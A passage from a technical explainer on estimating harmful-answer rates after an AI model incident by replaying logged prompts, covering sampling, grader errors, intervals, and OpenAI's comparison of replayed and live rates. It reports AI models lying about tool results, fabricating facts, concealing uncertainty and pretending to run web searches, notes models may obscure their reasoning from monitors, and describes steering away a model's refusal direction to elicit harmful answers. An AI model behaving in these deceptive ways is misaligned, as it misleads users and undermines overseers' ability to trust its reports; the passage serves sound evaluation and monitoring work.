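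Another of the bugs was in the sampling step. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* describes it as a miscompilation of the approximate top-k operation on TPU chips, meaning the compiler turned correct code into faulty instructions. The model's scores could have been right while the service picked the wrong tokens from them. Replaying the same weights on other hardware, or with a newer compiler, could have produced no faults. The per-prompt failure probability therefore depends on the sampling code and the chips as well as the weights. According to the same article, server load did not cause the bugs, so they were separate from the batch effects that Thinking Machines Lab described.

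The faults also ended on different dates. According to FAUN.dev, Anthropic rolled back the top-k fault on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and on September 12 for Opus 3. It fixed the routing on September 4, but finished the fix on Google's Vertex AI on September 16 and on Amazon's Bedrock on September 18. Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on September 17 on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025). A developer estimating how often such an incident occurred needs a separate exposure window for each fault, model and platform, because including prompts logged after a repair would lower the estimated rate.

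### More prompts or more runs of each

With a fixed number of replays, the developer can run many prompts once or fewer prompts several times. Let p be the failure probability of a randomly drawn prompt. The developer draws N prompts, runs each K times and averages the grader's labels, counting 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one.

For a prompt with failure probability p, the share of K independent runs that fail has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/K. The law of total variance gives the variance for a randomly drawn prompt as the variance of the means plus the mean of the variances, which is Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K. Averaging over N independently drawn prompts divides this by N:

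Var(estimate) = (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/K) / N.

Replaying more prompts reduces both terms of the variance, while running each prompt more times reduces only the second. With a fixed total of M = N × K replays, the variance is (K × Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)])/M, so running each prompt more times increases the variance unless all prompts have the same failure probability, in which case the variance stays the same.

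The invented incident has a rate of 12 per 100,000 turns. The table shows the standard error, per 100,000 turns, of an estimate from 200,000 replays for two ways the failures could be spread.

| Prompts | Runs of each | One prompt in 2,000 fails 24% of the time | Every prompt fails 0.012% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 40,000 | 5 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
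| 20,000 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

When failures are concentrated in a small share of prompts, running 20,000 prompts ten times each gives an error almost twice as large as running 200,000 prompts once each. A sample of 20,000 contains only about ten susceptible prompts on average, and could easily contain 7 or 13. Running each prompt more often measures the failure rates of those few prompts more precisely, but it doesn't correct for a sample that has too many or too few of them.

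K runs of one prompt are equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) runs of different prompts, where ρ = Var(p)/(E[p](1 − E[p])) is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. Here ρ is 0.24, so ten runs of one prompt are equivalent to about 3.2 runs of different prompts. Treating the 200,000 answers from 20,000 prompts as independent would give a standard error of 2.4, but it is actually 4.4. The correct calculation averages the runs of each prompt, then computes the standard error from those 20,000 averages.

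### When repeats still pay

Repeated runs help when the developer has already replayed every available prompt. In the case where it caught the fault after 50,000 turns, it can replay the whole exposure window, so there is no error from sampling prompts. If 25 of those prompts are susceptible, running each prompt once would estimate the expected count of 6 with a standard error of 2.1, and running each 20 times would reduce that to 0.5. If the developer wants to know how the version would have behaved on the next million prompts, the first 50,000 are only a sample, so variance between prompts adds error again.

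Repeats also make sense when preparing a prompt costs much more than running it. Restoring an agent's files and databases may take far longer than producing an answer. If preparation costs c₁ and each run costs c₂, the best number of runs is

K = √((c₁/c₂) × E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p)).

For the concentrated failures in the table, the second ratio is about 3.2. If restoring a container costs ten times as much as a run, K is between 5 and 6. A budget equal to the cost of 200,000 runs would then cover about 18,000 prompts run once, with a standard error of 8.1 per 100,000, or 12,500 prompts run six times, with a standard error of 5.9. For text prompts that need little preparation, the formula gives K below 1, so it is best to run each prompt once.

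Repeated runs can also show how concentrated the failures are. After a single pass over 200,000 prompts, the developer can run each of the 24 that failed 20 more times, for a total of 480 replays. If about a quarter of these reruns fail, the failures are concentrated in a small number of susceptible prompts, which an engineer can study to find the cause. If almost none do, the failures are probably spread thinly over many prompts, and rewriting the instructions for one type of question won't help much. The average share of reruns that fail is also an estimate of ρ, which the developer can use to plan further replays. The developer should exclude these reruns from the estimated failure rate, since the prompts were chosen because they had failed.

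### A model of how failures are spread

Some questions depend on the whole distribution of failure probabilities, such as how many prompts would eventually produce harmful advice if users kept asking for a new answer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) answer this kind of question for jailbreaks in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the prompts' failure probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). They also assume that repeated runs of a prompt are independent and have the same fixed probability of failure.

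The share of prompts that fail at least once in n runs is then 1 − B(α, β + n)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. For large n this is close to

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × n^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, so α sets how quickly the remaining prompts give way. The researchers estimate α and β from the number of failures for each prompt, which also works when some prompts have more runs than others.

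Tests of the method covered 159 harmful requests, three kinds of attack, two target models and two graders. From 100 runs of each request, the best version of the method predicted the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 runs, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Simply using each request's observed failure rate was off by 12.04 points, because it treats a request with no failures in 100 runs as one that can never fail. In a simulation with 159 prompts, 50 runs of each gave nearly as good an estimate of α and β as 1,000 runs, while adding prompts kept improving the estimate.

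The Beta assumption is the weak point for incident work. A Beta distribution implies that every prompt would eventually fail if run enough times, and Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fixed share of prompts never fails. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) needed that extension for its jailbreak tests because many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts. It also found that a single Beta curve couldn't describe the results, since some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and a long tail succeeded rarely. The shape of the curve near zero matters even more for incident work, because almost every prompt in an exposure window is harmless, while jailbreak tests use requests likely to cause trouble.

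The invented incident shows that extrapolation can go badly wrong. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the concentrated case (α ≈ 0.00038, β ≈ 3.17) gives the same rate of 12 per 100,000 and the same standard errors as in the table. But it predicts that about 225 prompts in every 100,000 would fail at least once in 1,000 runs. The true number is 50, because only one prompt in 2,000 can fail.

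The two distributions also lead to different conclusions about a complaint. Under both, a prompt that has failed once in the field has an expected failure probability of 24 percent. After ten runs without a failure, this falls to 7 percent under the Beta model but stays at 24 percent in the concentrated case, because every prompt that can fail does so at that rate. A developer can estimate the incident rate without the Beta distribution, because averaging over a random sample of prompts requires no such model.

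### Importance sampling for very rare answers

Suppose every prompt had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer. The 40 million turns in the exposure window would contain about 40 such answers, but 200,000 replays would most likely produce none. *Importance sampling* addresses this by drawing answers from an altered model, the *proposal model*, that produces dangerous answers more often, and then correcting the estimate for the difference between the two models.

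For one prompt, Angell and colleagues draw k answers x₁, …, xₖ from the proposal model and compute

p̂ = (1/k) Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

P(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model gives answer xᵢ, Q(xᵢ) is the probability that the proposal model gives it, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the grader labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal model can produce every answer that the original can.

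For example, suppose 100 of 500 answers from the proposal model are harmful, and each of those 100 is 2,000 times as likely under that model as under the original. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Running the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

To build the proposal model, the researchers use *activation steering*, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs and needs no new training. They record these signals for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and take the difference between the averages as the direction associated with refusing. Removing part of that direction makes the model refuse less often. Steering too hard would produce answers that the original model would almost never give and make the importance weights very uneven. They therefore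 blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, and can switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. From the switch onward, the two probabilities are the same and cancel out of the weight. They choose the settings that give the least variable estimates on a tenth of the requests.

On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 steered answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, the researchers report matching ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 steered ones. They also tested sycophancy and invented facts, with 20 leading questions and a separate steering direction for each. The method did at least as well as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer behavior. For the medication incident, the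 developer would need a direction for careless medical advice, since the direction for refusing might not produce it.

The method requires the model's weights, to steer it, and the token probabilities of both models. The developer has these if it kept the faulty version, but an outside investigator who can only send prompts to a service does not. The probabilities in the numerator must also reflect the temperature and any top-k setting of the live service, or the method will estimate the incident rate under the wrong sampling settings.

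Importance sampling reduces only the second term in the variance formula, the one for repeated runs. With 200,000 prompts and the concentrated failures, knowing each prompt's failure probability exactly would lower the standard error only from 2.4 to 1.2 per 100,000, because the prompts would still be a random sample. Oversampling the risky prompts, as in the stratified design, works better in that case. Importance sampling suits faults where a very large number of prompts each carry a tiny risk. Angell and colleagues haven't tested it on ordinary traffic, and describe doing so as a valuable extension.

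Grading mistakes also distort the estimate far more than in an ordinary replay. The weights average about 1 over all the answers, so in the example above the 400 harmless answers have an average weight of about 1.25. Wrongly flagging one of them would add, on average, about 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true value. A person should check every flagged answer that has a large weight.

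Long answers make the weights less stable, because each weight is a product over all the tokens that the proposal model influenced. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. The researchers give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations but no results for either.

The proposal model may also misbehave differently from the original. Suppose the faulty version usually harms users by telling them they can halve their dose, while the steered version nearly always tells them to stop taking the drug. A sample of 500 steered answers might contain no advice about halving, and the estimate would then leave out most of the harm. The estimate would still be unbiased in theory, because a very rare sample would include such an answer with an enormous weight. Comparing the method with ordinary sampling on prompts that fail often can catch some of these errors. The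 developer should also read harmful answers from ordinary runs of the faulty version and check that the steered version gives the same kinds.

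## Grading the replayed answers and computing the rate

After the replay, the developer has 200,000 new, unlabeled answers. The reported rate will depend on how the developer defines the behavior and how often the grader makes mistakes. When the behavior is rare, those mistakes can outnumber the real cases.

### Writing the test

The description "tells users that they can stop taking a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor" is clear enough to recognize the incident but too vague for labeling 200,000 answers. It doesn't settle whether to count advice to halve a dose, an answer that approves stopping and mentions a doctor only in its last line, or an answer to a user whose doctor has already agreed. Graders need a written test that covers such cases. For example, they might flag any answer that says the user may stop, skip or reduce a prescribed medicine without first speaking to a clinician,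 unless the user says a clinician has approved the change. If staff can't agree about halved doses, they can write a narrow test and a broad one and report both rates.

The people who check the grader must apply the same test as the grader. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) labeled answers by whether they repeated one planted false claim, while its grader looked for any error relative to a source text. People reviewed 25 answers that the grader seemed to have flagged wrongly and found no clear false alarms. Twenty-two contained some other real error, two had the wrong label and one was unclear. In the medication incident, a grader told to look for "dangerous medical advice" would also flag an answer that recommended an overdose of painkillers, and a labeler looking only for advice to stop medication would count that flag as a mistake.

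A quality grader already running on a developer's service could misclassify the fault in replayed answers if it has no category for it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a grader built into their own company's ordering agent for food and drink brands. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalization. In 125 of 220 test conversations it noted a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes described faults in the cart or in how the agent confirmed orders. It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The automatic pass-or-fail check did not use these scores, and it passed all 220 conversations. The samples are small and come from one product.

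Zhang and colleagues also found that their grader was worst at faults that depend on several turns, such as confirming an order with dairy in it after the customer has mentioned an allergy. The grader in an incident replay should therefore read the whole prefix, since an answer such as "Yes, that should be fine" may be harmful only because the user asked about stopping a medicine. But it should label only the new answer, as Williams and colleagues' grader did, because the earlier answers come from the log and flagging one would count the same harm again at every later turn.

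### Whether the grader needs the model's reasoning

The grader needs the model's reasoning for some tests, such as the one for fabricated facts, but not for the medication test, which concerns only the model's answer to the user.

When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader in their WildChat test, the average error on misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The test covered only a few categories and three models, so it doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant. It also measured forecast error rather than grading error, and forecasts from old public prompts were already off by a factor of 2.5, which could hide a good deal of grading error. In the larger comparison by Sheahan and Carroll, the grader without access to the reasoning still had the model's tool calls, so it could check some claims about tools.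 Tool calls help little in detecting concealed uncertainty, because the evidence for it is mostly in the reasoning.

If the log kept no reasoning, a developer comparing replayed answers with stored ones should grade both without it. The developer can then grade the replayed answers again, with their reasoning included, to see how many cases the first pass missed. The second pass may also miss some, because future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent, as Williams and colleagues warn.

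### Turns, conversations and users

The developer can't work out how many people received harmful advice from the rate per turn alone. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the 40 million turns came from 15.2 million conversations and that all 4,800 expected harmful answers fell in the 200,000 long ones. The rate is 12 per 100,000 turns however the answers are distributed among those long conversations. If they were scattered at random, about 4,740 conversations would contain at least one, or 31 per 100,000 conversations. If each affected conversation contained three, 1,600 conversations would be affected, or about 11 per 100,000.

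Replaying single turns estimates the rate per turn. It also gives an upper limit on the number of conversations and users affected, since neither can exceed the number of harmful answers. To estimate those numbers more closely, the developer has to know how harmful answers cluster by conversation and user, which it can learn only from stored answers. Similarly, Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest report rates per view and describe "user reach", the share of daily users who saw at least one prohibited item, as a separate metric. Measuring it would require sampling users and then each user's views, which they leave for future work.

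The developer should choose one unit to count before grading and not average across units. In one batch, Zhang and colleagues counted recurring patterns, and the automatic check caught 2 of 9. In another, they counted individual defects, and the check caught 0 of 23. They decline to combine the results because the percentages measure different things.

### Freezing the grader before counting

Suppose the grader flags 31 answers under the first version of its instructions. Staff read them, decide that seven are borderline and add an exemption, which lowers the count to 24. Each decision may be reasonable, but staff read only the flagged answers and didn't look for harmful ones the grader had missed, so their edits could only remove flags. The final count would then depend partly on when staff were satisfied with it and stopped editing.

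To avoid this, the developer can tune the instructions on a separate set of replayed answers and freeze them before running the grader on the 200,000. Williams and colleagues froze a grader prompt for each category before producing their estimates. They also registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, and nobody on the team looked at the production results until the day after they filed the final version. They later found that they had copied one of the earlier model's rates into the registration as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake had favored their method, and once they corrected it, their forecasts no longer beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Because the team had fixed its forecasts and scoring rules in advance, readers can see how the correction changed the result.

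The grader is also a model, so the developer should freeze its version and settings too. OpenAI had to recompute some of GPT-5's published test results because its graders had changed since the original report. The developer should also decide in advance what to do when the grader returns no usable label. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), 5.8 percent of 52,500 judgments were unreadable, and most of the failures came from the smallest model. The same share of 200,000 answers would be 11,600, hundreds of times the number of flags, so treating them all as harmless or all as harmful could badly distort the rate. Running the grader again on those answers should settle most of them, and a person can read the rest.

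### Checking the grader when harmful answers are rare

Developers normally check a grader by comparing its labels with human labels on a random sample of answers. At a rate of 12 harmful answers per 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 would contain at least one about one time in nine. Non-random samples can also be too small. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) used 200 human-labeled responses and reports that most of its harm categories had too few examples for reliable error rates.

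The developer needs two sets of labeled answers. It needs answers that people have confirmed as harmful to measure the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful answers that it flags. It can collect these from users' complaints, from reruns of reported failures, and by having people read suspicious answers picked out by a second grader that is set to flag too much. Complaints alone would probably skew toward blatant cases that any grader would catch. If the grader flags 80 of 100 confirmed harmful answers, its sensitivity is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 71 to 87 percent. The developer also needs a very large number of harmless answers to measure the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless answers that the grader wrongly flags.

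A few hundred unflagged answers are too few to show that the grader missed little. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a model to flag posts that revealed personal details about an AI agent's owner, then had people check both flagged and unflagged posts. They confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts (77.2 percent) and found 6 misses among 361 unflagged ones (1.7 percent). The paper calls the 1.7 percent a false negative rate, but it is the share of unflagged posts that were misses. The share of all disclosures that the model missed also depends on how many posts were unflagged. If 1.7 percent of the unflagged answers in the medication replay were harmful, the grader would have missed about 3,400 harmful answers, compared with 24 answers it flagged.

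A formula in *SemReuse* (2026), a paper on searching large text collections, shows how much reading would be needed. If M answers include at least A harmful ones, the chance that a random sample of m contains none is at most (1 − A/M)ᵐ. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 6 harmful answers remain among 200,000, someone would have to read a random sample of about 100,000 and find no harmful ones. Ranking the unflagged answers with the overinclusive grader and reading from the top is more practical.

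People also miss rare cases. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10 percent of the images were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1 percent of them. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate slightly, because voting reinforces an error that most voters make. In a later field experiment, 20 percent of the images to be labeled were cancerous, but the team raised the share to 50 percent among the images on which labelers received feedback. Both this change and asking for a probability instead of a yes or no reduced misses.

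Labeling chat answers differs from labeling cell images, but a labeler who sees one harmful answer in 8,000 will probably be no better at spotting it. The developer should mix in enough known harmful answers that labelers keep seeing them, and should not show labelers which answers the grader flagged.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

*Specificity* is the share of harmless answers that the grader leaves unflagged, or one minus the false positive rate. Flags come from harmful answers that the grader catches and from harmless ones that it flags by mistake, so

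flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders, as do several papers from 2026. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it works only if the grader flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones.

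In the invented incident, suppose the grader has a false positive rate of 5 per 100,000 and a sensitivity of 80 percent. It flagged 12 answers per 100,000, so the true rate is (12 − 5) / 0.79995, or 8.75 per 100,000, which gives about 3,500 expected harmful answers instead of 4,800. Of the 24 flags in the sample, about 10 would be false alarms and 14 real. Since the grader catches only 80 percent of harmful answers, the 14 real flags imply 17.5 harmful answers in the sample, and each sampled answer represents 200 served turns.

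False alarms distort the estimate far more than misses do when the behavior is rare. A grader that misses a fifth of the harmful answers lowers the estimate by a fifth, however rare the behavior is, but the effect of false alarms grows as the behavior gets rarer. A grader with a specificity of 99.9 percent would wrongly flag about 100 answers per 100,000, enough to hide the incident. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their grader mainly to reduce false alarms. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate, which would be 1.2 per 100,000 in the medication incident.

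Williams and colleagues report their graders' output without this correction. They compare forecasts and production rates graded in the same way, so much of the grading error should cancel out. It does not cancel when a developer estimates how many harmful answers an incident produced.

### The interval

The count of 24 flags is uncertain. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, which gives an exact 95 percent interval of 15.4 to 35.7 for the expected number of flags. At the lower limit, 24 or more flags would occur 2.5 percent of the time, as would 24 or fewer at the upper limit. Multiplying the limits by 200 gives roughly 3,100 to 7,100 harmful answers before any correction for the grader.

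The correction adds the uncertainty of the error rates. Suppose people label 20,000 harmless answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged one. That is a rate of 5 per 100,000, but the exact interval for a single event runs from 0.1 to 28 per 100,000. If the true figure were 0.1, nearly all 24 flags would be real. If it were 12 or more, all of them could be false. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

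[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here p is the flagged rate among n graded answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₀ and q₁ are the specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people labeled. With 20,000 harmless and 100 harmful labels, the second term is about four times the first and the third is negligible. People would have to label more than 80,000 harmless answers to make the uncertainty from the false positive rate as small as the uncertainty from the sample.

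There is a much cheaper method when flags are few, which is to have people read all of them. *SCARCE* (2026) uses the identity

true rate = flagged rate × precision / sensitivity,

where *precision* is the share of flags that are real. If clinicians confirm 14 of the 24 flags, the true rate is 12 × (14/24) / 0.8, or 8.75 per 100,000 again, but the developer no longer needs to know the false positive rate. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the 14 confirmed cases.

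| Method | Expected harmful answers | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 24 flags | 4,800 | 3,100 to 7,100 |
| Correct with a false positive rate from 20,000 labels | 3,500 | 0 to about 9,000 |
| Confirm 14 flags by hand and divide by a sensitivity of 80 percent | 3,500 | 1,900 to 5,900 |

The last interval treats the sensitivity as exact. Including the uncertainty from measuring it on 100 harmful answers, 80 of them flagged, hardly widens the interval. But if it had been measured on only ten harmful answers, eight of them flagged, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. That uncertainty alone would put the total anywhere from about 2,900 to 6,300.

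Lee and colleagues also work out when correcting a grader gives a more precise estimate than having people label random answers. None of the seven graders they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark built from people's preferences between pairs of model replies. The grader in the medication incident would also narrowly fail to meet it, even with an unlimited number of graded answers. The grader is useful here because it cuts the number of answers clinicians must read from 200,000 to 24.

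The developer should measure the grader's error rates on the faulty version's own answers. Reusing rates measured for another model would save labeling, but it can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two graders mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, sensitivity plus specificity minus one (a standard summary of a test's quality, 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one) was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

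Fiedler recommends checking that quality summary before trusting any corrected estimate, but it is a poor guide when the behavior is rare. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the summary is 0.79995 if the false positive rate is 5 per 100,000 and 0.79988 if the rate is 12 per 100,000. The corrected estimate is 3,500 harmful answers in the first case and zero in the second.

Newer methods, such as prediction-powered inference, adjust the grader's average by the error seen on labeled examples. Fiedler finds that one of them gives steadier estimates than the classical formula when the grader is poor. But Lee and colleagues find that these methods become biased when harmful answers are more common in the labeled set than in the answers being measured, as they are when a developer collects harmful examples on purpose. The classical formula avoids that bias if the grader's error rates are the same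 in both sets, but it would still be wrong if the collected examples were unusually blatant.

### Several turns from one conversation

The Poisson interval assumes that flags are independent. But a user who persuades the model to give one harmful answer may go on to get more, so flags often cluster within conversations. This has little effect in a uniform sample of one turn in 200, where a 50-turn conversation has less than a 3 percent chance of contributing two or more turns. Clustering is a bigger problem if the developer samples whole conversations, for example because restoring their context takes substantial resources.

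For rare flags, the standard error of the count is about √(Σc²), where c is the number of flags in each conversation. If the 24 flags come from 24 conversations, the standard error is √24, or 4.9. If they come from eight conversations with three flags each, it is √(8 × 9), or 8.5, and the interval should be about 1.7 times as wide.

A *cluster bootstrap* handles uneven cases. The developer draws conversations at random from its sample, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample, and then recomputes the rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95 percent of the results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar comments. The researchers resampled 82 papers 10,000 times, and each time they also redrew the grader's sensitivity and specificity, because these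 were estimated from a small number of labels. If the same users appear in many conversations, the developer should resample users instead.

### When the grader flags nothing

If the developer replays 100,000 turns and the grader flags none, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is 3 per 100,000, by the same rule as for a prompt that never fails in repeated runs. Over 40 million turns, that is up to 1,200 harmful answers, or 1,500 if the grader catches only 80 percent of them. The limit of 3 is one-sided, and the two-sided method that gave 15.4 to 35.7 for 24 flags gives an upper limit of 3.7 for zero flags.

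If the grader flags nothing, the correction formula fails: with a false positive rate of 5 per 100,000, it gives a negative rate. A bootstrap doesn't help either, because every resample also contains zero flags and the interval has no width. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction of the grader's output can recover the true rate in this case. In one of their batches, the automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. A developer that gets zero should test the grader on known harmful answers before reporting an upper limit.

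*Jeffreys smoothing* replaces a count of K flags in N answers with (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is never zero. Williams and colleagues use it because they measure errors as ratios, and a ratio to zero is undefined. It hardly changes the rate for 24 flags in 200,000 answers, which rises from 12 to 12.25 per 100,000. With zero flags, though, the result depends only on the sample size. Zero flags in 100,000 answers becomes 0.5 per 100,000, or 200 harmful answers over the window, and zero in 10,000 becomes 5 per 100,000, or 2,000. A developer should publish the zero and its upper limit, and use the smoothed figure only where a calculation needs a nonzero number.

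Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard when they looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 production conversations. They assumed that they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. On those assumptions, finding none rules out new kinds more common than about 2.9 per 100,000. A simple zero count in the same sample would rule out anything above 0.4 per 100,000, but only if they could recognize a new kind from a single example.

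## Why the replayed rate and the field rate differ

The replayed rate may be wrong even if a developer draws a fair sample, restores the context and corrects for the grader's mistakes. The best published evidence on the size of the error is OpenAI's forecasting study, in which Williams and colleagues compared replayed rates with the rates they later measured in live ChatGPT traffic.

### OpenAI's test of replay against live traffic

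The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 come from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. For each release, the team replayed a uniform sample of an earlier model's conversations through the new model, as part of a method it calls deployment simulation. It searched the answers for previously unknown kinds of misbehavior and graded them for known ones. It then ran the same graders on the new model's live traffic.

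The researchers used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader for 20 categories. Eleven cover forbidden or sensitive content, such as harassment and the encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly cover ways of misleading the user, such as lying about what a tool returned.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, then improved the replay setup and registered a revised set on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the live results. The team made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively, so those are weaker evidence.

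Across the three forecast releases and 20 categories, the forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast of 10 for a true rate of 20 counts as the same error as a forecast of 100 for a true rate of 200. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the live rate. OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger than the median error of 1.5.

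### How much the correlation shows

Some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the live rates. GPT-5.4's live rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 turns, for reasoning that mentions being tested, to 322.3 for fabricated facts. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's live rates.

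The team had registered a test of the simulation against that simpler forecast. It scored each forecast by

−[θ log p + (1 − θ) log(1 − p)],

where p is the forecast rate and θ is the live rate. A lower score means that the forecast made the live result less surprising. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur about two times in three.

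This scoring rule gives common behaviors the most weight, so a few categories decided the outcome. The simulation would have had the better average if the fabricated facts category had been left out. It forecast lying about tools very well, and would have been much further behind without that category.

The comparison also depends on how much the live rate changed. The simulation came closer to the new live rate than the previous model's rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This makes sense because the previous model's rate is already a close estimate when little has changed. Incidents usually involve a large change, so the result for the 11 categories is more relevant to them, though it comes from only one release.

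### Where the GPT-5.4 forecasts missed

The table gives nine of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 turns.

| Category | Forecast | Live rate | Live rate ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
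| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 0.7 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

In this study, replay was more likely to undercount harm badly than to overcount it badly. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were below the live rate, seven were above it and one matched. That split could easily be chance, but the low forecasts also missed by more. Nine of the 12 were off by a factor of more than 1.5, while none of the seven high ones were. The forecasts for the 11 content categories add up to 221.5 per 100,000 turns, compared with 311.5 live.

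Chance may explain part of the gap for the rarest categories, since a rate of 1.3 per 100,000 means about four flags in 300,000 replays. It can't explain the gap for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches that began with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search of the simulated answers would have caught this behavior before GPT-5.1's release, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 missed about 95 percent of it. They acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

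### Separating environment error from prefix shift

A forecast can be wrong because of prefix shift or because of environment error, which arises when the replay setup differs from the live service. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations.

Let F be the forecast from replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, S the rate from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own, and L the live rate. Then

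L/F = (L/S) × (S/F).

L/S is the environment error, because L and S share a model and a source of prompts and differ only in setup. S/F is the prefix shift, because S and F share a model and a setup and differ only in prompts. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the setup halves the rate and the older prompts raise it by half, the forecast is a quarter too low.

Environment error was the largest source of error in the worst misses. The team calculates that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so its environment error was a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations would therefore have given at most about 4 cases per 100,000 turns, compared with 35.2 in live traffic.

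The researchers mainly suspect the mismatched sampling pipeline, which they have since fixed. Tools that depend on outside data are another possible cause. Calculator hacking can only happen if the model calls the browsing tool, so it might almost disappear in a replay that presents the tool differently. The researchers didn't test that explanation.

Replayed rates seem to be much closer to live rates for faults in the text of an answer. For nine content categories and three pairs of consecutive models, the study lists a simulated rate for the older model as well as the newer one. The older model's figure appears to come from replaying it on its own conversations. If so, the replayed rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the live rate in 25 of 27 cases, with a median error of a factor of about 1.2. For hateful content, GPT-5.1 had a replayed rate of 37.9 per 100,000 and a live rate of 38.0.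 The two exceptions were extremism in GPT-5, which had a live rate of only 0.1 per 100,000, and harassment in GPT-5.1, which had a replayed rate of 34.2 and a live rate of 70.4.

### What this implies for an incident

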